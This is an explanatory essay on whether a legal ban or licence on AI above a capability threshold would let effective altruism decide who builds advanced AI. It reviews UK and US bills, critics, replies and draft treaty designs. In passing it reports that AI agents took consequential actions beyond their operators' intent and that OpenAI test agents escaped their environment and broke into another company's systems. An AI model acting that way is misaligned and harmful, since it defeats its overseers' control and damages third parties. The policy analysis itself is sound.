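# Would a ban or licence on AI above a capability threshold let one movement decide who builds it?

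## What would a limit on AI capability do, and what is the objection to it?

In Britain and the United States, a company can train an artificial intelligence (AI) system more powerful than any that exists without anyone's permission. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want to ban or license AI development beyond a set level of capability, and in September 2026 bills to do so reached both the UK Parliament and the US Congress. One of many objections to such a limit is that whoever runs it decides who may build the most advanced AI. Critics who raise this objection argue that in practice a single movement would make that decision, and they usually name effective altruism.

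Proposed bans aim mainly at superintelligence, while licensing and testing schemes aim at frontier models. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would far outperform the best humans at nearly all mental work. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Anthropic's Mythos was one in the spring of 2026, and the company withheld it from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks.

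Whether the rule is a ban or a licence, it needs a threshold. A capability threshold is based on what a system can do, such as breaking into a computer network without human help. This tracks the danger directly, but a regulator can only confirm a capability by testing a model that somebody has already built. A compute threshold uses the amount of calculation that goes into training as a proxy for capability. This is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers by a computer. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, which makes it convenient for regulators, but the proxy becomes less reliable each year because training methods improve and the same capability takes less calculation.

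### Four kinds of rule

A prohibition bars everyone from developing systems above the threshold. A variant exempts a single authorised project, perhaps a national or international laboratory. Licensing lets any developer build or release a system if it obtains an authority's permission. This is usually compared to the approval of medicines, and the researcher David Manheim proposed a monitoring agency on that model in a 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises. Mandatory testing or audit is the least restrictive of the four. A company may build a model without permission, but before release it must have the model or its safety claims examined by a public body or a third-party evaluator.

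Real proposals can fit more than one of these categories. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims as a gap in British law. The committee appears to want testing, but its proposed regulator could also pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A test that a company must pass before it may release a product also works much like a licence. A pause is a prohibition while it lasts, but whoever decides when and for whom it ends may be running a licensing system.

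### Why supporters want one

Supporters argue that nobody knows how to keep control of a system much more capable than its makers. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that engineers grow these systems from data instead of writing them line by line, so even the developers cannot see how they work inside, and that capabilities are outpacing the research meant to control them. He wants governments to act because one company's caution does not solve the problem if a rival presses ahead. Examples came in the summer of 2026, when the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute in which AI agents took consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. Supporters also think a limit is enforceable for now, because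 a single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips and satellites can spot the largest data centres. Miotti expects a limit to become unenforceable as algorithms and hardware improve.

### The bills

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), a lawyers' summary of the introduced version, gives a definition of superintelligence almost identical to the one in ControlAI's draft.

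ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system by the harm it can do, not by how it compares with a clever human. Such a system can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Developing, deploying or operating one would be a crime. Individuals would face up to life in prison, and companies a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The prohibition binds the Crown, so the British state's own projects would not be exempt.

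Most of the draft's machinery sits well below that line, at what it calls precursors. The Home Secretary would monitor the supply of computing power and would have to list four skills for restriction:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

The draft means an AI system that can do any of these things without meaningful human direction. Work meant to materially improve any of the four capabilities counts as facilitating superintelligence and falls under the main offence. Even an unintended improvement creates a presumption that the developer ran a substantial risk. A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead where a reasonable person would have stopped. A separate clause bans pursuing automated AI research, in which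 AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems without human approval at each stage. A frontier developer could therefore break this law long before it had anything resembling a superintelligence.

Sobel's bill has little chance of passing. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. On the day it was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but were exploring narrower national security measures. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban, but the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Mondaq, in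 *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, gave 13 November as the date for the second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles, and expected the bill to go little further.

Burnham's language has since become more urgent. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and he promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his four proposed guardrails, which cover human oversight, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit, but do not include a ban.

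The American legislation is broader. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It combines three of the measures described above: a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on other advanced AI, and then a licensing system. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above a compute threshold, which the House bill sets at 10²⁵ operations. Afterwards, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

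The bill's definition of superintelligence is less settled than the British one. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, which The Standard published after the bills were introduced, gives the first test as whether an AI surpasses human abilities across most fields. A ban on systems that match people would apply much earlier than a ban on systems that surpass them, and could cover systems that few researchers would call superintelligent.

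Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee, and neither has become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the legislation unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Its chances may have improved since then. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda. But bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the sponsors will have to introduce theirs again in January 2027. They would also need President Trump's signature or the votes to override his veto, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release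 of new models.

ControlAI also has a separate American draft bill, which it had shared with congressional offices in both parties by September 2026, according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. The draft would prohibit superintelligence but, unlike the Sanders and Casar bill, would not impose a general pause on AI development. ControlAI advised on the Sanders and Casar legislation too, according to *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report from Mynet.

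### The movements

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces its ideas to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that distance does not change the duty to save a life. Its early institutions dealt with charity. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to compare charities by their results. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes are now global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, including the risk from AI.

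Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, developed within EA and supplied much of the argument for that last cause. If the future could hold vast numbers of people, preventing extinction looks more valuable than almost anything else. The rationalist community has a separate origin. It formed online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligence might kill everyone. According to the explainer in The Standard, it shares many members with EA, as well as a habit of reasoning in probabilities. The AI safety community is a coalition of researchers, funders and campaigners who try to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. It draws on both movements but includes people with no attachment to either, and many effective altruists spend their time and money on other causes, such as malaria or the welfare of battery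 hens.

Support for a ban cuts across these groups. Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues for a ban on the grounds that no state has an interest in a technology that would strip all states of their sovereignty. In a column for *The Atlantic*, which Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) reports, Sanders instead attacks Silicon Valley's transhumanism, the hope of using technology to move beyond human nature, and quotes the Pope against it.

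Effective altruists had no agreed policy to impose when limits on AI first came under serious debate. In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who, according to Astral Codex Ten, all thought the technology dangerous. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop. Manheim wanted a pause until a regulator was ready. Others preferred to pause just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have the most advanced models to study. Nora Belrose opposed any pause, partly because she expected it to push research into countries and illegal laboratories that cared less about safety. Quintin Pope objected to regulation that would concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer corporations. The debate shows that believing AI was dangerous did not commit people to a ban. Because the participants were invited, it cannot show how many effective altruists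 held each view, and three years of progress in AI may have changed some of their minds.

The movement's ties to AI companies complicate the question further. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he is not part of EA, but Karnofsky is his brother-in-law and former roommate, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor before his conviction for fraud, was an early investor in the company. Amodei favours slowing AI development, but Miotti says that would not address the threat and wants a prohibition. Some people inside the companies support the ban. Cappelletti names an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among those who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill.

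### The objection in five premises

The argument that a limit would let one movement choose who builds advanced AI can be set out like this:

1. The rule creates a gatekeeper, someone with the legal power to decide which developers may pass the threshold.
2. The gatekeeper must use judgement.
3. One movement supplies or shapes that judgement.
4. So that movement chooses who builds advanced AI.
5. It has no right to.

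The bills give the first three premises some initial plausibility. A ban that applies to everyone has no obvious gatekeeper, but under ControlAI's draft a minister still decides which skills and resources to restrict. In its rules on precautions, an improvement in a restricted skill is "material" if a person with expertise in evaluating AI would consider it meaningful, so the outcome depends partly on who those experts are. The American bill would also create an advisory board of experts. ControlAI, which wrote the British text, is a campaign group. Miotti previously worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* notes, so ControlAI clearly belongs to the AI safety community. That alone does not make it an arm of effective altruism, and treating the AI safety community and effective altruism as interchangeable would make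 premise 3 seem better supported than it is.

Premise 4 relies more on the earlier steps than any other part of the argument. Drafting a bill or advising a minister gives the movement influence, but to choose the builders, its preferences would have to determine who may build AI above the threshold, even when ministers, courts, companies and other lobbies disagree. If premise 3 shows only that effective altruists are among the people a regulator listens to, premise 4 does not follow.

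The fifth premise is a moral claim about legitimacy, meaning an authority's right to make a rule and the reason people bound by the rule have to accept it. Someone could grant the first four premises and still reject the fifth, for example because an elected legislature had knowingly handed over the power and could take it back. Conversely, a critic who decides that effective altruists have no special hold over AI policy may still think that no small group of officials and experts, whatever their philosophy, should decide who builds the most powerful technology in the world.

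## Who says a limit would favour one movement, and what do they argue?

Defenders of open software made an early version of this objection in 2023, and they worried more about large companies than about effective altruism. American conservatives later named effective altruism when they made the objection, mostly in September 2026. Critics on the left had already attacked the movement for years, but they distrust its Silicon Valley opponents just as much.

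### Open development

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) gives the most careful version of this argument. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models, and his essay began as a review of a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for frontier models and an authority to enforce them, perhaps by licensing. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

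Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, just as nobody can make a computer that can't send a blackmail email. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore keep the model away from the public and let people use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The company's staff would still have the full model and could retrain it for new tasks, study its internal workings and use it to build a better successor, so their lead over everyone else would grow.

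He thinks licensing makes this worse because a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing model. He predicts an "undemocratic licensing board having the final say in who has access" to build the technology, and thinks such a board could become the most powerful group in the world. People who crave power would then try to join the government departments that make these decisions or the companies that already have the models.

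Howard argues for premise 1, that the rule creates a gatekeeper, and premise 5, that the gatekeeper has no right to choose. He takes premise 2 for granted, since a board with the final say has to use judgement. But he does not argue for premise 3, which concerns whom the gatekeeper would listen to. He expects the rule to benefit people who work at a few large companies, or who are rich or ruthless enough to train or steal their own model. A critic of effective altruism can use his account of the gatekeeper but needs other evidence for premise 3.

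Howard had no AI licensing board to study, so he argues mostly from incentives, with some support from the general historical claim that large gaps in power lead to violence and subjugation. If AI progress stalls, he thinks licensing would be an unnecessary burden that society could live with. His warning applies only if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is also the scenario that worries people who want a limit. In that case, Howard wants the strongest models to be open to everyone, because he thinks most people are not malicious and would use them to create and protect. Miotti and others who want a ban think the danger comes from systems that nobody can control, and that more copies of such a system would not help.

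Two of the essay's claims now look weaker. Howard wrote that developing a model cannot do harm, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Howard could reply that running a model with access to other systems counts as use. But a rule on use would then have to apply inside the developer's laboratory before release, which is close to the rule on development that he opposes. He also thought there was plenty of time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Three years of fast progress make that forecast look overconfident. His warning about concentrated power does not depend on that forecast, and gets stronger as AI becomes more capable.

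His view of enforcement fits poorly with his fear of the board. He thinks limits on computing power would fail because people around the world could pool the graphics chips in their gaming computers, and governments could stop them only by watching personal computers. If he is right, the board would not have the final say. Thieves and wealthy states could get round it, so it could stop only law-abiding developers without much money. That might still be unfair, but it is a weaker power than choosing who builds advanced AI. Supporters of a limit think limits on computing power could be enforced, because almost all of the most advanced chips come from one manufacturer.

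Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published *Why AI Will Save the World* a month before Howard's essay. He borrowed an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it was immoral, and bootleggers welcomed the ban because they could sell illegal drink. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He expected the believers to get the law passed and the companies to benefit from it, which is a problem for anyone who cites him in support of premise 4. Andreessen also invests in AI start-ups, so he has a financial stake in the outcome.

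### The American campaign of 2026

In 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed effective altruists, rather than worries about jobs or privacy, for so many Americans' distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) describes his theory of a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires whose backers included Sam Bankman-Fried.

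The charge spread much further after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. DataRepublican recalls in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* that right-wing influencers soon suspected an organised campaign. They began tracing the funding of non-profits such as METR, which tests AI models, and kept finding effective altruists. Dario Amodei also published an essay within days of Coxon's post, asking the industry to slow down.

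Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company that works for the US military. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026), published in The Free Press on 14 September, he calls effective altruism the unseen force behind the debate on AI safety and accuses its followers of trying to "restrict your access to the most important technology of the 21st century". He compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who believed they understood the future better than anyone else and could therefore force others to comply. Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that Sankar also used X to liken the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

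Sankar mostly argues for premises 3 and 5. To show the movement's influence, he points to its ideas and money in the institutions that build AI and want to govern it. His evidence about its motives includes Bankman-Fried's promise, before his conviction, to give away his fortune to protect humanity. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, Sankar treats this as a warning that the language of effective altruism can hide self-interest. It may well do so in some cases, but one donor's fraud is poor evidence about researchers who never worked for him, and it is irrelevant to what a licensing authority would do.

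The comparison with Lenin also leaves out how a limit would come about. Lenin's party took power by force, while the people who want a ban on superintelligence are asking legislatures to pass one, and the British government has already refused. Every law compels people, including laws that Sankar presumably supports, so compulsion alone does not make a group a vanguard. He would need to show that the movement could get its way against the wishes of elected politicians (premise 4).

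An *Economist* leader offers better evidence for Sankar's suspicion, though it finds most attacks of this kind too crude. The leader, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, says effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they wanted people who took AI's risks seriously to control it. The magazine thinks they have partly succeeded, though competition between their companies has probably sped AI up. So at least some people in the movement did want to build AI themselves. However, they did so by founding companies when no law limited anyone, and a ban on going further would bind those companies first.

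The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, makes the accusation most directly in *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*. It divides the "doomers" into two camps. The first is effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area, who would like to halt AI but, failing that, want a few approved developers who share their values to build it under close supervision. The second is companies such as Anthropic, which accept that AI is dangerous and offer to manage the danger themselves. The article says both camps want to install "permanent gatekeepers" and shut out open-source developers, small companies and auditors who disagree with them.

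The Dossier comes closer than any other conservative text to making the full argument, from the existence of a gatekeeper to its choice of builders. Its weak point is the fallback, a list of approved developers. The Dossier does not name an effective altruist who has asked for such a list or quote a bill that would create one. ControlAI's draft bill would not create one, since it binds the British state along with everyone else. Quintin Pope argued against this kind of concentration in the 2023 debate that effective altruists hosted.

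The Dossier's main evidence is an analogy with the COVID-19 pandemic, when social media companies began by removing misinformation and, it says, ended up running a censorship regime with the Biden administration's approval. People still dispute that description. If it is fair, it supports premise 2, because it suggests that officials can stretch a word like "safety" to cover things nobody had in mind at the start. Officials could do this no matter who advised them, so the analogy is a reason to worry about any gatekeeper but provides little evidence about effective altruists in particular.

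*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleges a premeditated campaign to win public support for a slowdown, largely on the basis of who funded or employed whom. It also cites the fact that a leader of a group that supported an open letter has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015. The account shows that he knows the movement, but it isn't evidence that anybody planned a campaign.

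### Statements from the Trump administration

Officials have been blunter than the essayists, with less explanation. In mid-September the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Sacks, who by then had left his White House post but still advised Trump, was arguing that groups with ties to effective altruism wanted tougher rules that could make America less competitive. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes him calling the warnings about AI a "regulatory capture strategy", although people who make that charge usually say the winner would be Anthropic rather than the movement.

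None of these statements is about who would choose the builders. The administration says it worries that America would slow down while China did not, but that objection would apply equally to a limit no effective altruist had supported. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, instead accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission", according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. In February Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that work without human intervention. A company that sets terms for its own product has power over the government as a customer, but Anthropic had that power because it built the model, which it did without a licence.

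Forlini thinks opponents of regulation attack effective altruism to discredit broader public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The attacks began right after the heads of several AI companies asked for a slower pace, which fits this explanation. If that was their aim, they had not succeeded by late September, when a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

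The following week, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that they had obtained a longer document, a memo circulating in the White House. A political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote it, so it is not a statement of government policy. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. A passage on "the Anthropic knot" covers his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run a large funder of AI safety work. These claims concern premise 3. The adviser's evidence is a set of family and professional relationships, which may explain how ideas spread but cannot show that anyone in government acted on them.

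### The critique from the left

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older hopes of using technology to remake human beings and spread through space. In a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argued that these beliefs descend from twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build AI with general human abilities. In Truthdig's *‘Before It's Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres, a former longtermist, describes giving talks at the movement's institutes and publishing dozens of articles defending it, before concluding around the end of 2019 that people could use longtermism to justify extreme actions.

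These critics distrust the accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, because they think accelerationists and supporters of a limit want to build the same thing. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes this argument about Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of a halt. According to the review, they too want a superintelligence, and soon, but only once safety research has caught up and its makers can control it. If so, the two sides disagree about timing, and neither is asking the public whether it wants a superintelligence at all.

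If this is right about Yudkowsky and Soares, it matters how a limit is written. A ban that ends when experts declare the problem solved gives those experts, most likely safety researchers, a great deal of power. The Dossier reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction. This argument is much weaker against a permanent ban, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose. Sanders also attacks Silicon Valley's transhumanism, which shows that a politician can share much of the left's suspicion of these ideas and still want a limit.

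The left also treats the two sides alike because of their ties to wealth. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes a struggle over AI policy between effective altruists and a "techno-fascist right" that partly overlap, and notes that Peter Thiel and Elon Musk have both funded parts of the effective altruism movement. It argues that effective altruism appeals to the very rich because it excuses great wealth as a means of doing good later. New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* likewise discusses effective altruism and longtermism, alongside Musk's and Andreessen's support for Trump, as ways Silicon Valley's wealthy have come to shape politics. Both articles are closest to premise 5, but they object to rule by a class of rich technologists, not just by one movement.

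The breadth of the TESCREAL label makes it hard to use in support of premise 3. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* argues that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. The label covers most of Silicon Valley, so it is easy to find members connected to any AI policy, but it also groups together people who want opposite policies. Andreessen opposes limits on AI and Yudkowsky wants development to stop. A "movement" that includes both has no shared preference about who should build AI, so it cannot use a licensing board to pick its preferred winners.

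Some criticism from civil society is milder and does not rely on any of the five premises. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but argues that people talk too much about superintelligence when highly capable models already need governing. This complaint is about priorities, and someone who shares it might want stricter rules on today's AI than effective altruists do.

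### The movement's other beliefs

Much of the writing against effective altruism criticises its followers' moral views rather than limits on AI. The adviser who wrote the White House memo accuses them of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and also raises abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* discusses Peter Singer's views on infanticide and a 2015 article by William MacAskill and Amanda Askell about killing predators to reduce animal suffering. DataRepublican reports that Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to the movement, gave 32 shrimp the same "moral weight" as one human, but acknowledges that the think tank's researchers do not present such figures as absolute ratios.

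These views don't show whether a limit would let effective altruists choose who builds AI, because having unusual opinions, such as those about shrimp, doesn't determine how much influence people have on a licensing board. The views would matter if the movement got that power, because they might affect how it used it. The same is true of the movement's make-up. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, about 69% were men, 75% were white and the average age was 32. Such a group would be unrepresentative if put in charge of a powerful technology, but the survey does not show that anyone would put it in charge.

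Warnings about AI are not false just because some of the people giving them hold odd beliefs. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* is scathing about the popular versions of all three philosophies it covers. It finds it worrying that so many people who fear AI belong to that world, but does not conclude from this that AI is fine.

### The replies

Anthropic's leaders deny that they belong to the effective altruism movement. Curi and Caputo quote Daniela Amodei, who told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology". They also quote Askell, who works on Claude's constitution and said that effective altruism was not a theme of the organisation. These denials and Dario Amodei's own are hard to check because effective altruism has no formal membership, and critics point instead to the company's early staff and funders.

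Peter Singer answers at greater length in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a Project Syndicate article. He writes that he first took the Defense Department's post for satire. He objects that the memo brings up his most controversial ethical opinions without showing that they influenced the movement. He also denies ever having been an AI doomer, and says he has often criticised the attention that some effective altruists give to extinction. He says the first public attempt to link Amodei's call for a slowdown with effective altruism came in Emil Michael's interview on 15 September, but Sankar's essay had made much the same charge a day earlier.

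Singer's main evidence is a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with effective altruism. In it, 61% said they would spend the movement's resources on the present suffering of humans and animals, and 35% preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He admits that concern about AI has since grown a lot, both inside and outside the movement. In December he told the Associated Press, in an interview published by Mint as *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, that equating effective altruism with slowing AI down was a "complete mischaracterization".

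The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement but does not direct it, takes the same position. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that the movement now emphasises AI safety most, but that global health and development has for years received much more money (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He thinks the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" that people sometimes genuinely misunderstand them.

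These are good answers to the claim that effective altruism is a campaign against AI. They are weaker against premise 3, which does not depend on most effective altruists caring about AI. A minority with enough money and expertise could shape the advice that a regulator gets, even if all the others worked on causes such as malaria nets. When the movement's defenders discuss its achievements, they also tend to claim the influence that its critics accuse it of having. A second reply, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), which Suzi Jamil posted on Singer's Substack, credits effective altruists with inspiring the heads of AI companies to call for a slower pace. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that the movement is now large enough to be "really influencing the world".

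Singer also cites an Ipsos poll, published in March, in which 66% of American adults agreed on the need to slow AI development. That is far more people than have ever called themselves effective altruists, which makes it hard to describe a slowdown as something the movement wants to impose on an unwilling public. But people can want AI to slow down and still object to a particular group of experts deciding which companies may continue.

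Hoeijmakers's other point bears more directly on premise 4. He told AFP that effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, which he thinks is good even though the movement's story sometimes goes untold. Nobody in the movement can instruct a regulator, or a former member who now works for one, to approve Anthropic and turn down a rival. Sankar and The Dossier would probably answer that no instruction is needed if the regulator's advisers learned to think about AI in the same places and would reach the same answer on their own. Whether they would depends on how many there are, what jobs they hold and how often they agree.

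## How could such a rule let a group choose the builders?

A limit on AI needs people to run it. They have to set the threshold, decide who may exceed it, judge whether a system is safe, grant exemptions and revise the rule when it goes out of date. Somebody also has to appoint them. Premise 1 is that these people form a gatekeeper, and premise 2 is that they must use judgement. Both concern how a rule works, so readers can check them against the clauses of published designs.

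The four designs below range from a ban on everyone to a check before release. The test case for each is a new laboratory that wants to train a model above the threshold and publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run or alter it. The laboratory has money and good engineers but no ties to the AI safety community. If a limit lets that community pick the builders, this laboratory would probably lose out to better-connected rivals.

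### A ban for everyone

The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The new laboratory's application would fail because its run exceeds that limit, regardless of its competence or its plans for open weights. Anthropic and the Pentagon would be refused too, because each state also promises not to conduct such runs itself.

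For training runs between a hundredth of the banned size and the banned size itself, a laboratory needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present at the data centre. They check that the training code uses only techniques on an official whitelist, but either side can withhold approval or demand changes, and the article does not limit their reasons. A laboratory with an original training method would first have to get it onto the whitelist.

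Researchers can ask the treaty's technical body to clarify or move the boundaries of forbidden research, but private laboratories have almost no other way to be heard. Only states can use the dispute procedure, so if an American inspector turned down a French laboratory, France would have to complain to a council on which the United States has a veto.

The United States and China start as the only members of that council. Together they appoint the technical body's director-general for four years, renewable once, and can recall him or her. Either can veto the body's decisions. Amendments need only the council's consent. Other states may recommend changes, but the council can ignore them. The director-general can immediately change the compute thresholds or the boundaries of forbidden research where delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves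 it.

The technical body can also exempt runs above the ban's threshold if they are for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology or anything else the director-general considers safe. A general-purpose model with open weights would be unlikely to get an exemption. A laboratory that could describe its run as a safety evaluation might have a better chance, which gives safety researchers an advantage over most developers, though either superpower could block the exemption.

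So even this ban has gatekeepers, the governments of the United States and China, but the draft gives MIRI no seat. Someone who fears control by effective altruists may also dislike control by these two governments, but that is a different objection.

### One authorised project

Two years earlier, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single, highly secure facility that alone could train AI above a "Horizon Threshold". Its member states would ban everyone else from doing so, and national authorities would audit training runs between that threshold and a lower one. Miotti founded ControlAI.

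The new laboratory itself could not apply to MAGIC, but its staff could apply for jobs there. The paper lists expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and international representation as things the selectors should consider, but it does not name the selectors. It also does not specify how member states would vote, who would appoint the director or whether a rejected scientist could appeal.

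In this design the staff build the AI, so the way a selector interprets the undefined phrase "conflicts of interest" can strongly affect who the builders are. One selector might exclude anyone who owns shares in an AI company. Another might exclude people who have campaigned for open models, or people whose last employer depended on grants from donors worried about AI. These readings would produce very different staffs.

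MAGIC would rule out the plan for open weights. Its scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and agree not to do similar work after leaving. The project would vet its research before sharing it with other scientists, including those in member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues say some versions could lend computing power to outsiders through a "compute bank", but its operators would monitor what people used it for.

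Two other features would add to MAGIC's power. It would lower the threshold as training methods improved, so work that other laboratories could legally do one year might be reserved for MAGIC the next. It would also have to decide when its own models were safe enough to make more capable. The proposal suggests a monitoring agency to check that MAGIC follows the best safety techniques, but doesn't explain who would run the agency or whether it could overrule MAGIC.

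*Taking control* (2023), another paper on the same consortium, proposes that innovation resume once "world leaders and AI experts" have determined that it would be safe and beneficial. It presents this as democratic oversight, presumably because the leaders would be elected. But if the leaders have to wait for the experts to agree, whoever picks the experts holds a good part of the power.

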